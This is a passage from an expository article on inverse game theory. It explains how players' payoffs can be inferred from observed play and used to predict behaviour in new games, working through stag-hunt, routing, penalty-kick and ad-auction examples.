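Even so, noise rules out many of the games that previously fitted the record. Freihaut and Ramponi inferred rewards 10,000 times from play in their Markov game. When the observed players were noisy, the inferred rewards created no new pure equilibria and correlated more strongly with the true rewards than those inferred from exact Nash play. The hunters' equation may explain why. A mismatch can be an equilibrium only if neither x nor y is positive, which the equation allows only if y is −46.5 or lower. Any sensible limit on the size of payoffs excludes this. Losing an equilibrium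 is easier, since any negative y removes the one in which both play Hare.

Larger games leave more of the payoffs undetermined. In the seven-driver routing game, the other drivers' routes can combine in 4,096 ways. For each combination, a driver's choice depends only on the three payoff differences between their own four routes. Each driver therefore has 12,288 unknown differences, but their route frequencies supply only three equations. In a Markov game with two players, ten states and four actions each, a player's reward consists of 160 numbers. The player's policy supplies 30 independent numbers, so 130 remain free. Ten of these are the state values, which are also free for a single agent. The other 120 arise because the reward also depends on the opponent's action.

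The calculation for the hunters also assumed that the observer knows λ. An observer who doesn't know λ can't determine the size of the payoffs, because doubling λ and halving both payoffs leaves behaviour unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies this problem in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It fixes the overall size of the payoff weights by assumption, then estimates the noise along with the weights. In its simulations, assuming a size up to ten times too large or too small made the estimated noise wrong by the same factor, but the estimates of the features' relative importance were still accurate. Such an error doesn't harm predictions for a new game if the players are as noisy there as in the observed game, because their choices depend on the same ratio of payoffs to noise.

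### Is there only one noisy equilibrium?

The hunters' equation has three solutions at λ = 5, so a game with noisy players can have more than one quantal response equilibrium. An observer who knows the payoffs and the noise level may therefore still not know how the players behave. This contradicts Freihaut and Ramponi's argument that such a game has a unique quantal response equilibrium, which is part of their reason for recommending noisy players.

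Enough noise guarantees a unique equilibrium. When a hunter's partner becomes more likely to play Stag, the hunter does too, but in this game the hunter's probability changes by at most λ times the change in the partner's. If λ is below 1, each response is therefore smaller than the change that caused it. So there can't be two different equilibria, because the gap between the partner's probabilities in the two would have to produce an equally large gap in the hunter's. The condition λ < 1 is stricter than necessary, since the hunters have a single equilibrium until λ reaches about 3.59, and three above that. The same argument works in any normal-form game for a small enough λ, but how small depends on the payoffs, because tripling them has the same effect as tripling λ.

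In a zero-sum game, the quantal response equilibrium is unique at every noise level, a result that *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* and Virk and colleagues both use. They represent noise as a bonus for randomising, which gives each player exactly one best reply to any strategy the opponent plays. Equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are also interchangeable, so if a game had two equilibria, each player's strategy from one would be a best reply to the opponent's strategy from the other. A player with different strategies in the two equilibria would then have two best replies to the same strategy, which is impossible.

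Inference from observed play still works when the game has several equilibria. The equation for x and y holds at whichever equilibrium the hunters are playing, and the observer can read the frequencies from the record. Multiple equilibria become a problem only when the observer tries to predict play in a new game, which may also have more than one.

### Assumptions that restore identification

An observer with too few equations can try to reduce the number of unknowns by expressing payoffs in terms of measured features. Suppose the hunters care only about meat, and a shared stag gives each of them 3 kilograms while a shared hare gives each 1. If w is the value of a kilogram, then x = 3w and y = w, and the single equation becomes 2.762w = 2.762. So w = 1, and the observer recovers both payoffs correctly. The same approach could reduce the seven drivers' 12,288 unknown differences to two or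 three weights. But if the hunters also enjoy each other's company, the observer has a second weight to find and still only one equation.

Zero-sum payoffs also help because both players' behaviour then depends on the same payoff table. With m actions for one player and n for the other, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* combines m − 1 equations from the first player with n − 1 from the second. These are usually too few to determine all mn entries in the table, so the paper also assumes that payoffs are a weighted sum of d known features. The weights are identifiable if and only if the matrix of coefficients in these equations has rank d, which requires d to be at most m + n − 2.

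A penalty kick shows how the condition works. The kicker shoots left or right while the goalkeeper dives left or right. Suppose the kicker's payoff is a if the keeper dives the wrong way, plus b for shooting left, the kicker's stronger side. The keeper's payoff is the negative of this. If the kicker shoots left with probability p and the keeper dives to that side with probability q, then at λ = 1

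a(1 − 2q) + b = log(p/(1 − p))

a(2p − 1) = log(q/(1 − q))

With a = 3 and b = 1, the kicker shoots left about 57.8 percent of the time and the keeper dives that way about 61.4 percent of the time. Substituting these frequencies into the keeper's equation gives a, and the kicker's equation then gives b. If the kicker shot equally often to both sides, the coefficient 2p − 1 would be zero. The keeper would then be indifferent between the sides whatever the value of a, so a would remain unknown. Whether the rank condition holds therefore depends on how the players play, as well as on the rules and the choice of features.

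For zero-sum Markov games, the paper applies the same equations in every state, with weights shared across states. It first finds the value of each joint action, including its future consequences, and then works backwards from the last step to recover the immediate rewards. Potential-based shaping prevents identification for a single agent in a single environment, but it doesn't here if the rank condition holds. The condition fails whenever some combination of the features is equivalent to a bonus just for being in a state, because such a bonus doesn't affect choices.

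The third assumption is separable rewards, which Freihaut and Ramponi use for games that aren't zero-sum. A player's reward is separable if it is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own action and another that depends on the opponent's:

R(s, a, b) = R_A(s, a) + R_B(s, b)

For the hunters, separability would mean that the advantage of Stag over Hare is the same whatever the partner does, so y = −x. The equation then has one solution, x = 2.762 and y = −2.762. This solution is unique but wrong, because separability excludes the part of the payoff that gives the hunters their only reason to care about each other's choices. In any one-shot game, the other players' actions don't affect how a player with separable payoffs chooses.

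Separability is more plausible in Markov games, where an opponent can still influence which state comes next. Freihaut and Ramponi consider two environments with different transition probabilities. If the opponent follows the same policy in both, the opponent's contribution cancels and the rank condition for a lone agent applies. If the opponent's policies differ, the observer must also estimate R_B. With |S| states and |B| opponent actions, the matrix then needs rank |S|(|B| + 1) − 1. (This is the rank given in their appendix. Their main text gives a larger one, which is impossible because it exceeds the number of columns in the matrix.) They also show that an observer can recover a player's average reward without separability by comparing two opponents, provided the average reward is the same against both. This condition holds, for example, when opponents affect only which state comes next.

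### Picking one reward anyway

Many methods return a single reward even when many fit the data. When the rank condition fails, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* suggests either keeping all the weights that fit, up to some limit on their size, or choosing the smallest. For the hunters, choosing the smallest would give x = 2.93 and y = −0.18. This estimate looks close to the truth, but its negative y would make Stag always the better choice.

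MA-AIRL, a method by Lantao Yu, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon (2019), chooses a reward by changing the model of how players reach equilibrium. It assumes that players revise their actions in turn, each responding noisily to the others' current actions, until the frequencies of joint actions stabilise. It then looks for rewards that make each player's recorded action as probable as possible, given the others' simultaneous actions. For large games, it trains a classifier, as MA-GAIL does, but builds the classifier's score from a reward term and a shaping term, γh(s′) − h(s). The shaping term is meant to absorb the part of the score that only reflects potentials, and training is meant to settle on one of the rewards that fit.

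MA-AIRL assumes that players respond to each other's current actions, and when they do, the method is a good way to learn how a partner's choice affects them. But the two hunters choose independently, so each plays Stag 94 percent of the time whether the partner plays Stag or Hare. Under MA-AIRL's assumption, that pattern means that the partner's action makes no difference. The estimate is again x = 2.762 and y = −2.762.

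The table compares what these choices imply for a hunter who meets the partner who plays Stag 10 percent of the time.

| What the observer assumes | x | y | Predicted rate of Stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility is proportional to meat | 3 | 1 | 35% |
| The smallest payoffs that fit | 2.93 | −0.18 | 61% |
| Separable payoffs, or revision in turn | 2.76 | −2.76 | 94% |
| Stag is much better against a Hare player | 2.5 | −6.9 | over 99% |

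All four rows fit the original record equally well, so the differences between their predictions come entirely from the assumptions.

### Can noise explain any behaviour?

Every calculation in this section with noisy players assumed a particular form for the noise. In a quantal response equilibrium, a random amount is added to each action's expected payoff, and the player takes the action with the highest total. The exponential formula follows if these amounts are independent draws from the extreme value distribution. Researchers usually choose this distribution for convenience.

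*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok, 2008) proves that the theory rules out no play in which every action has some chance of occurring, if the payoffs are known but the distribution of the noise is not. In any normal-form game, some distribution of noise with an average of zero makes such play a quantal response equilibrium. This remains true if the random amounts must be independent across a player's actions, or if they must all have the same distribution. The theory begins to exclude behaviour only under both restrictions together.

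Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give an example of how this can happen. (They were responding to a 2004 draft, which is why their reply has the earlier date.) Someone chooses between an option worth 1 and an option worth 2. The better option has no noise. Noise adds 2 to the worse option's apparent value with probability 0.9 and subtracts 18 with probability 0.1, so it averages to zero. The worse option therefore seems to be worth 3 in 90 percent of cases, and the person chooses it in those cases. The model fits this behaviour perfectly, but only because someone designed the noise to fit it.

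An observer who knows neither the payoffs nor the distribution of the noise learns nothing about payoffs from the choice frequencies in a single game, since every payoff table fits those frequencies under some noise distribution. But Haile and colleagues mention a 1994 result by the economist Steven Berry showing that, once the noise distribution is fixed, any choice frequencies determine the average payoffs of the actions, up to a constant.

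Goeree and colleagues accept the theorem but reply that the noise in the example is absurd. They propose four requirements for any sensible form of noisy choice: every action has some chance of being played, small changes in payoffs cause only small changes in behaviour, raising an action's payoff makes that action more likely, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. The example breaks the last requirement. Haile and colleagues use their theorem to object to treating a good fit in one game as strong evidence for the theory, not to criticise the theory itself, and Goeree and colleagues largely agree with that objection.

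The requirements make the theory testable, but how much they exclude depends on the game. Suppose both hunters play Stag at the same rate and have the true payoffs. If that rate is above 25 percent, Stag pays better than Hare, so the rate should be above 50 percent. Any rate between 25 and 50 percent therefore contradicts the theory. If the observer can choose λ freely, the exponential formula excludes only this same range, so it can fit three quarters of all possible rates. Haile and colleagues warn that a good fit may mean little in symmetric two-action games like this one. The formula is much more restrictive with three or more actions, because varying λ moves the predicted frequencies only along one or a few curves in the space of possible frequencies.

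An observer with data from several games can test the model much more strictly by requiring the noise to be the same in all of them. The hunters' rate of 94 percent gives λ = 1. If all payoffs are now halved, the same λ predicts that they play Stag about 72 percent of the time. If they still played it 94 percent of the time, an observer who could choose a new λ could explain this by setting λ = 2. With λ fixed at 1, that rate would show that something in the model is wrong. Haile and colleagues recommend tests of this general kind, which restrict how the noise can vary across related games.

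An observer needs the same restriction to predict play in a new game, and whether it is reasonable depends on what the noise represents. If the noise consists of mistakes in calculation, it may well carry over to a similar game. But Haile and colleagues point out that it can also represent parts of the players' utility that the model omits. The value of an omitted motive may depend on what the others do, so the noise could change with their behaviour. Some experiments suggest that simple noise is not enough to explain play. Haile and colleagues report that Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber (2000) couldn't fit asymmetric two-action games with one λ for both players and proposed a separate λ for each. In an asymmetric game of matching pennies, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2003) rejected independent, identically distributed noise but could fit the data after adding a parameter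 for risk aversion. An observer who had ruled out risk aversion might have attributed the same behaviour to unusual noise.

### How hard is the calculation?

Finding payoffs that explain an equilibrium is often easier than finding the equilibrium of a known game. Once the observer knows the frequencies of play, each equilibrium condition compares two average payoffs that are linear in the unknown payoffs, so linear programming can find payoffs that satisfy all the conditions. The difficulty is the number of unknowns, since each player has kⁿ payoffs in a game with n players and k actions per player.

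Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers (2015), in *Inverse game theory: Learning utilities in succinct games*, studied games in which a few parameters determine the whole payoff table, such as routing games on a known map. If the observer knows the structure of the game, their algorithms find utilities consistent with a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the observer must also infer the structure, such as which players affect one another, the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. In a routing game, knowing the map therefore reduces the number of unknown payoffs and keeps the search for them manageable.

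*Inverse Game Theory* (2025) states that existing methods either work only for specific games or scale poorly as the number of players grows. It therefore restates the problem as an inverse variational inequality, a single condition that combines all the players' equilibrium requirements. The method is meant for general games with many players.

Prediction also requires solving the new game, which can be harder than inferring the players' preferences. Freihaut and Ramponi note that computing even one Nash equilibrium of a general Markov game is intractable. An observer might therefore quickly find preferences that fit the observed play, but still be unable to calculate how players with those preferences would behave in a large new game.

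## How can play in an unseen game be predicted when the utilities stay uncertain?

The same record of the two hunters supported very different predictions, depending on which payoffs the observer assumed. Waugh and colleagues avoid assuming particular payoffs. Their method predicts the players' joint behaviour directly and requires the prediction to be reasonable whatever the players want.

### A condition that covers every utility function

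Utility is again a weighted sum of measured features, with the same unknown weights w for every player. The observer also needs to link what players want to what they do, so Waugh and colleagues assume that players prefer joint play with lower regret. This is weaker than assuming an equilibrium, because the players may have a lot of regret as long as they would rather have less.

Let σ be the observed joint play and σ̂ the prediction. The prediction is strongly rational if

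Regret(σ̂ | w) ≤ Regret(σ | w) for every w

If the inequality holds for every w, it holds for the players' real weights, so the observer doesn't have to find them. The prediction is then within ε of an equilibrium under the real weights whenever the observed play is. If the inequality failed for some w, those could be the real weights, and the players would then prefer what they actually did to what the observer predicts. A utility of zero everywhere fits any record, but it does no harm here because it makes both sides of the inequality zero.

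### From infinitely many conditions to a few

A computer can't check this condition directly, because there are infinitely many possible weights and each inequality multiplies unknown weights by unknown probabilities. The hunters' game shows how to eliminate the weights.

Suppose again that meat is the only feature, with 3 kilograms each for a shared stag and 1 each for a shared hare. The hunters follow a shared coin, so both play Stag in half the record and both play Hare in the other half. The table lists how much meat the first hunter would gain by replacing one action with the other.

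| Outcome (first hunter, second hunter) | Replace Stag with Hare | Replace Hare with Stag |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | −3 | 0 |
| Stag, Hare | +1 | 0 |
| Hare, Stag | 0 | +3 |
| Hare, Hare | 0 | −1 |

Replacing every Stag with Hare reduces the hunter's meat by an average of 1.5 kilograms over the record, and replacing every Hare with Stag reduces it by an average of 0.5. If hunters like meat, neither change helps them, so their regret is zero. If they dislike it, their best deviation is to replace every Stag with Hare, and their regret is 1.5 times the size of the weight they place on meat.

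Now let p(HS) be the predicted probability that the first hunter plays Hare while the second plays Stag, and let p(HH) be the probability that both play Hare. In the prediction, replacing every Hare with Stag changes the first hunter's meat by 3p(HS) − p(HH) on average. For hunters who like meat, strong rationality requires this number to be at most 0. For hunters who dislike it, the number must be at least −1.5. Together these give

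−1.5 ≤ 3p(HS) − p(HH) ≤ 0

The weight drops out, and what remains is linear in the predicted probabilities. The upper limit means that when the first hunter plays Hare, the partner must play Hare at least three times as often as Stag. The same two limits apply to replacing Stag with Hare, and to the second hunter.

With several features, each deviation changes several averages at once, so it corresponds to a point in a space with one axis per feature. The observed play gives one such point for each deviation. Waugh and colleagues prove that a prediction is strongly rational if and only if each of its own points is a weighted average of the observed ones:

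r_f(σ̂) = Σ_g η_f(g) · r_g(σ) for every deviation f

Here r_f(σ̂) is the average change in features that deviation f would cause in the predicted play, and the numbers η_f(g) are non-negative and add up to one. For the hunters, the weighted averages of −1.5, −0.5 and 0 are exactly the numbers from −1.5 to 0.

One direction of the proof is short. If a predicted point is a weighted average of the observed points, then under any weights w its gain is the same weighted average of the observed gains, which can't exceed the largest of them. For the other direction, suppose a predicted point lies outside the region that the observed points span. A flat surface can then separate it from that region. Let w be the direction at right angles to the surface, pointing towards the predicted point. Under these weights the predicted deviation gains more than every observed one, so the prediction isn't strongly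 rational. (The published proof uses linear programming duality, which amounts to the same thing.)

Waugh and colleagues call the set of predictions that satisfy these constraints the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope. An observer who knows something about the weights can relax the constraints. For example, if every weight must be positive, each predicted change only has to be at or below some weighted average of the observed changes.

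The number of constraints depends on which deviations the observer considers. A driver with four routes has 256 possible rules for changing routes, but only 16 that replace one route with another (four of these change nothing). Using only those 16 can make the prediction less accurate. If the observed play is an ε-correlated equilibrium, the prediction may have regret of up to Aε, where A is the largest number of actions any player has. In a two-player game with a constant total payoff, the method can also recover independent strategies. If the players are within ε of a Nash equilibrium and the observer considers only deviations to a fixed action, the two players' predicted action frequencies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

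### Choosing the least committed prediction

Many predictions usually satisfy the constraints. Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ σ̂(a) log σ̂(a), which is the most evenly spread. This choice minimises the worst-case log loss when the true play could be anything that satisfies the same constraints.

For the hunters, a uniform guess breaks the rule, because replacing Hare with Stag would gain 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5 kilograms. The highest-entropy prediction that satisfies the rule assigns 28 percent probability to both playing Stag, 43 percent to both playing Hare and about 14 percent to each mismatch. If the hunters like meat, this prediction has a log loss of at most 1.84 bits per round, whichever correlated equilibrium they follow. The uniform guess has a log loss of 2 bits per round.

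Solving the maximisation through its dual, an equivalent problem with one variable for each constraint, gives the prediction an exponential form:

σ̂(a) ∝ exp(−Σ_f θ_f · r_f(a))

Each θ_f lists the feature weights for deviation f, and r_f(a) is the change in features that f causes at outcome a. An outcome is therefore unlikely if players would gain a lot by deviating from it. In the hunters' game, only each hunter's deviation from Hare to Stag matters, with θ = 0.22 for both hunters. This gives relative weights of 1 for two Stags, 0.52 for each mismatch and 1.55 for two Hares, which are proportional to the percentages above.

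The dual problem is to find the θ that minimises

Σ_f max_g [θ_f · r_g(σ)] + log Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm begins with θ = 0, a uniform prediction. For each deviation f, it finds the observed deviation that would gain most under the current θ_f and subtracts the predicted change r_f(σ̂) from that deviation's change. The result is the gradient, and the algorithm takes a small step against it. In the hunters' case, the predicted gain from replacing Hare with Stag starts at 0.5, while the record allows at most 0. Each step therefore raises θ, which makes mismatches rarer and shared hares more common, until the gain is zero.

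The dual also has far fewer variables. In the seven-driver routing game, with 112 deviations and four features, it has 448, compared with 28,928 when solving directly for the probabilities and the η's. But every step still requires a sum over all 16,384 outcomes, which becomes impractical with many more drivers unless the game has a simple structure, such as each player affecting only a few others.

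The θ's have the form of utility weights. Waugh and colleagues show how to average them into a single estimate of w, but the prediction doesn't use this average.

### Two routes to a new game

An observer can predict play in a new game by learning from a family of games and defining each deviation the same way in all of them. For example, "replace the main road with the back road" makes sense on both dry and wet days, even though the travel times differ. The observer averages regret over the observed games and learns one set of θ's. For a new game in the family, the observer calculates its features and puts them into the exponential formula with the learned θ's.

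This is quick, but the constraints apply only to the average over the games in the data. Suppose the hunters' hares shrink from 1 kilogram to half a kilogram each. With the old θ of 0.22, the formula predicts play that has no regret in the old game, but in the new game it predicts play in which a hunter could gain 0.28 kilograms on average by replacing every Hare with Stag. Learning from a wider range of games should help, although regret could still be high in a rare game even if the average is low. If the new game has an action unlike any in the old ones, such as a new motorway, there are no θ's for deviations to it.

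The other route doesn't need shared deviations. It assumes what Waugh and colleagues call transfer rationality:

Regret_new(σ̂ | w) ≤ κ · Regret_old(σ | w) for every w

The constant κ limits how much regret may grow between the games. If the players did well in the old game under some set of weights, the prediction must have them do well in the new game under the same weights. The observer then maximises entropy again, taking the predicted deviations from the new game and the observed deviations from the old one.

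The two routes can give quite different predictions from the same record. The table shows their predictions when a shared hare gives each hunter 2 kilograms instead of 1, with κ = 1.

| Prediction | Both Stag | Mismatch | Both Hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old game | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| New game, old θ's | 23% | 23% | 54% |
| New game, transfer rationality | 25% | 43% | 32% |

Under transfer rationality, the predicted share of outcomes where both hunters play Hare falls even though hares have become more valuable. A hunter playing Hare now needs the partner to play Hare only one and a half times as often as Stag, instead of three times. This lower threshold allows more mismatches, and maximising entropy produces as many as it allows. Nothing in the record suggests that more valuable hares would make the hunters coordinate less.

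Transfer rationality can also be impossible to satisfy. Suppose a driver's two old routes always took equally long. The driver then had no regret, whether they hate delay or enjoy driving. In the new game one route is 10 minutes faster, and the prediction gives it probability q. A driver who hates delay could save 10(1 − q) minutes on average by always taking the fast route, and one who enjoys driving could add 10q minutes by always taking the slow one. Because the old regret was zero, both of these gains would have to be zero, and no q makes them both zero. A larger κ doesn't help, because it only multiplies the old regret. Each set of weights has an equilibrium in the new game, but a single prediction has to satisfy the condition for every set of weights.

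Waugh and colleagues therefore let the prediction miss the constraints by an amount ν and subtract a penalty Cν from the entropy. The prediction's regret can then exceed its limit by at most ν times the total size of the weights. For the driver, ν is smallest, at 5 minutes, when the prediction is an even split between the routes. An even split is a sensible forecast for an observer with no evidence about whether the driver minds delay. An observer who assumes that drivers dislike delay can drop the weights that favour it, and always taking the fast route then satisfies the constraints.

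The penalty C also limits the total size of the weights that the method considers, so it excludes the real weights if their total size is greater than C. When the observer has no idea of this size, Waugh and colleagues suggest first fitting the old game without slack and using the size of the averaged estimate. They used this approach, with slack, to predict traffic in the altered routing games.

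### Which equilibrium will the players choose?

Knowing the payoffs exactly would not sharpen the predictions in the table. Waugh and colleagues point out that strong rationality treats the players as indifferent between correlated equilibria. If the hunters had always played Stag, or always played Hare, the method would still predict a 28 percent chance that both play Stag and a 43 percent chance that both play Hare in the old game, as it did for the shared coin. In each case the hunters have no regret if they like meat, and the method keeps almost no other information about them.

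This is a poor forecast for a group that has settled on one equilibrium. If the hunters always play Stag in the new game, the transfer prediction loses 1.98 bits per round and the prediction from the old θ's loses 2.15, compared with 2 for a uniform guess. The highest-entropy choice limits the loss when the observer has no idea which equilibrium to expect, but the record often contains a strong hint about which one.

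One way to use the hint is to require each player's average features to match the record, which also keeps the players' total utility the same under any weights. Hunters who always play Stag get 3 kilograms each, and they can average that only if both always play Stag, so the prediction becomes exact. Hunters who always play Hare average 1 kilogram each, but the predicted chance that both play Hare rises only to 50 percent, with the rest spread evenly over the other three outcomes, because an occasional shared stag makes up for the meat lost when their choices differ. A stricter option is to require the prediction to match the record's regret for each deviation separately. In the old game, this recovers both conventions exactly.

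Carrying such constraints over to a new game can also rule out the habit that the observer wants to preserve. If a shared hare now gives each hunter 2 kilograms, a group that keeps playing Hare will get 2 kilograms each, which violates a constraint requiring the old average of 1 kilogram. The observer should carry over the convention instead, but has to decide how to describe it. "Play Hare", "play what worked last time" and "play the equilibrium with the highest payoff" may all fit the same record but predict different play in the next game.

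Laboratory groups have sometimes carried conventions from one game to another. When people play a long series of similar stag hunts in which the payoffs change each round, the groups that develop a convention tend to settle on the equilibrium with the highest payoffs. This suggests that groups can learn a principle as well as a habit of choosing one action. But in experiments where groups learned to cooperate in a repeated stag hunt and then moved to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they didn't keep cooperating, even though cooperation could have been an equilibrium there too.

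In *Learning by Similarity in Coordination Problems*, Steiner and Stewart (2007) model players who rely on their experience of similar games. In their model, behaviour spreads from games with extreme payoffs and only one equilibrium to very different games. Suppose some stags are so dangerous that Hare is the best choice whatever the partner does. A hunter who meets a slightly less dangerous stag remembers that partners played Hare in similar hunts, so plays Hare too. That experience then shapes the next hunt, and so on. If people learn like this, the equilibrium they choose in a new game depends on the whole range of games they have met, and an observer may have seen only a few of those.

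### Searching for payoffs under Nash equilibrium

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, look for payoffs instead of predicting play directly. They assume that the observed strategies are a Nash equilibrium and that the payoffs have a known form with unknown parameters. They then search for parameters under which the players have as little as possible to gain by deviating:

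min over parameters, max over deviations: Σᵢ [gain of player i from deviating]

The inner maximum, called exploitability, is like the Nash gap but adds up all the players' gains. The algorithm alternates between small changes to the deviations that increase the gains and small changes to the parameters that reduce them. When exploitability reaches zero, the parameters explain the record.

The payoff tables that explain a record of play form a convex set, because a table halfway between two that explain the record also explains it. The search therefore has no isolated solutions to miss. Equilibria lack this property. Both hunters always playing Stag is an equilibrium, and so is both always playing Hare, but the halfway point, where each hunter tosses their own coin, is not. In suitable one-shot games, including all those with finitely many actions and payoffs linear in the parameters, the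 average of the algorithm's parameters comes within ε of an explanation after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². The bound for Markov games grows as 1/ε¹⁰, so making ε ten times smaller multiplies the bound by ten billion.

The formulation covers all the payoffs that explain the observed play, whereas the method of Waugh and colleagues keeps only the highest-entropy prediction. But each run of the algorithm returns just one of these payoffs, and Goktas and colleagues stress that it generally can't identify the true one. In their simulated markets, when only the buyers' budgets were unknown and the goods were perfect substitutes, the algorithm recovered the true parameters in all 500 markets. When it also had to infer how buyers valued the goods, it recovered them in 12 percent. The average exploitability was still only 0.012, so most of the wrong parameters explained the observed play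 almost perfectly.

When the observer has only samples of play, Goktas and colleagues search together for payoffs and an equilibrium that reproduces the data on average. They call the pair a simulacrum. The pair predicts play, which payoffs alone do not, but because the search includes finding an equilibrium, the algorithm can guarantee only a solution that small changes don't improve. In a model of the Spanish electricity market, the simulacrum's price forecasts had half the mean squared error of ARIMA, a standard method for forecasting time series. According to the paper's dates, both the training and the test data include 2018. The forecast was also for a familiar game, since only supply and budgets changed over time in the model, while the market's rules and participants stayed the same.

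### Players who are still learning

Both methods so far assume that the recorded play comes from one fixed pattern. But advertisers who bid for space beside search results change their bids as they learn, sometimes several times an hour. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) replaces the equilibrium assumption with a weaker one, that each player learns well enough to do nearly as well over the whole record as they would have done by always making the single bid that was best in hindsight.

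An advertiser's utility is the value v of a click times the number of clicks, minus the cost. Suppose a higher bid would have brought 20 more clicks a day for $60 more, and a lower bid would have lost 20 clicks and saved $30. If the advertiser had no regret, 20v ≤ 60 and 20v ≥ 30, so a click is worth between $1.50 and $3. If the observer allows regret of up to $10 a day, the range widens to between $1 and $3.50. Each possible value is paired with the regret it implies. In this auction model, the set of these pairs is convex, and the observer can compute it directly from the data.

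Sometimes no value is consistent with zero regret. If the higher bid would have cost only $20 more, the value could be at most $1, but the comparison with the lower bid would still require at least $1.50. The smallest regret that reconciles them is $5 a day, at a value of $1.25. Nekipelov and colleagues choose a single estimate in a similar way, but measure regret relative to what the best bid would have earned. In a week of data from nine advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing, about 30 percent of the listings fitted with almost no regret, and typical bids were about 60 percent of the estimated value. Nobody outside the firms knew the true values, so these data can't show whether the estimates were right.

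In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the bidders' values and can check estimates against them. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) tried every value from 1 to 60 for each bidder and chose the one with the least regret. Nisan and Noti (2017) report in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* that this was only slightly better than assuming an equilibrium. They propose averaging over all the candidate values instead, with weights that fall exponentially as regret rises.

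An example from their paper shows why this helps. A player chooses between Up, which pays an unknown x if the opponent plays Left and nothing otherwise, and Down, which pays 9 against Left and 10 against Right. The opponent played Left 68 percent of the time, and the player chose Down 89 percent of the time. Regret is smallest near x = 13.7, where the two actions pay the same. If x were 10, the player's regret would be only 0.33 per round, because the player rarely chose Up, the worse action. If x were 17, it would be 2.08, because the player would have chosen the worse action most of the time. Values of x below 13.7 are therefore more plausible than values above it, and the weighted average is about 10.2, close to the true value of 10. Over 108 sessions of such games, the typical error (root mean square) was 3.41 under the equilibrium assumption, 3.25 with the least-regret value and 2.29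 with the weighted average.

These methods estimate values, but the observer must still predict what a learning player will do when conditions change. Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2019), in *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents*, predict choices without settling on one estimate of the values. Their agent repeatedly chooses among k options whose costs change every round. The observer sees the costs and the choices but not what the options are worth to the agent. The observer keeps every list of values that is consistent with the past choices and a known limit on the agent's regret. Each round, the observer predicts the option that would be best under the largest share of those lists. Whenever the prediction is wrong, the agent's actual choice rules out some of the lists.

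Alaei and colleagues judge the predictions by regret, because nobody can foresee a choice between two equally good options. If the agent's total regret after T rounds is at most f(T), the regret of the predicted choices is at most proportional to k⁴(f(T) + 1) log T. When f(T) log T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks to zero. But the constants in the proof are so large that, even with four options, the guarantee isn't useful until well past 100,000 rounds. That is a lot of rounds for a person, though not for an advertising platform. The method also treats the other bidders only as a source of changing costs. If a new auction rule leads all the bidders to adjust to one another, the observer can't know those costs in advance.

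## How few observations are enough?

Some methods need fewer than 100,000 observations. In a simulation with seven drivers, the method of Waugh and colleagues came close to its best predictions after 16 observations, partly because it estimates much less than the full pattern of play.

### Estimating averages instead of outcomes

The routing game with seven drivers and four routes has 16,384 outcomes, so an observer who records one a day for 476 days will miss at least 15,908. But Waugh and colleagues use these observations only to estimate how much each deviation, in which a driver replaces one route with another, would change each feature on average. Each driver has 12 possible deviations, so the group has 84. With four features (travel time, distance, fuel and time spent stopped), the observer needs 84 × 4 = 336 averages.

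Every recorded day contributes to every average. If a driver took the main road, the observer can calculate from the map how long the back road would have taken in the same traffic. Replacing a route the driver didn't take that day changes nothing, so the day adds a zero to the average for that replacement.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that such an average, taken over T independent days, misses its true value by more than a fraction ε of the range of possible values. That chance is at most 2exp(−2ε²T), which is about 1 in 6,800 for ε = 0.1 and T = 476. The chance that any of the 336 averages misses by that much is at most 336 times as large, or just under 5 percent. This bound holds even though all the averages come from the same days.

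Solving for T gives the main sample bound of Waugh and colleagues, their Theorem 9:

T ≥ (1/2ε²) · log(2|Φ|K/δ)

|Φ| is the number of deviations, K is the number of features and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, no deviation's estimated regret exceeds its true regret by more than εΔ‖w‖₁, whatever the weights w are. Δ is the range of regret in a single feature, and ‖w‖₁ is the total size of the weights.

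The logarithm appears because the chance of a miss falls exponentially with the number of days. One average would need 185 days, while 336 averages need only 476. The table varies one factor at a time.

| Change to the routing example | Days needed |
|---|---|
| None (error 0.1, confidence 95%) | 476 |
| An eighth driver, so 65,536 outcomes | 482 |
| Eight features instead of four | 510 |
| All 1,785 rules for changing routes | 629 |
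| Confidence of 99.9% | 671 |
| Error of 0.05 | 1,902 |
| Error of 0.01 | 47,530 |

Adding an eighth driver quadruples the number of outcomes but requires only six more days of observation. Halving the error, however, quadruples the number of days required. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes nearly three times as many days as the game has outcomes.

An error of 0.1 is fairly large. Suppose that changing routes could shorten or lengthen a driver's trip by up to 30 minutes. The range is then 60 minutes, so an error of 0.1 means that the estimate of an average saving could be off by 6 minutes. Waugh and colleagues define Δ as the maximum possible regret, which would be 30 minutes here, but the constant in their formula is correct only if Δ is the full width of the range. An observer who sets Δ to 30 and wants an error of 3 minutes needs 1,902 days. The formula in the 2011 paper by Waugh and colleagues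 gives this number directly because its constant is four times as large.

The bound covers all possible weights at once. Waugh and colleagues also prove a version for one fixed set of weights, such as the drivers' real ones. This version doesn't depend on the number of features, and 372 days are enough.

### Low regret is not accuracy

A strongly rational prediction has no more regret than the record it comes from. So after 476 days, the observer can be 95 percent confident that the prediction's regret under the drivers' real weights is at most slightly above the drivers' own.

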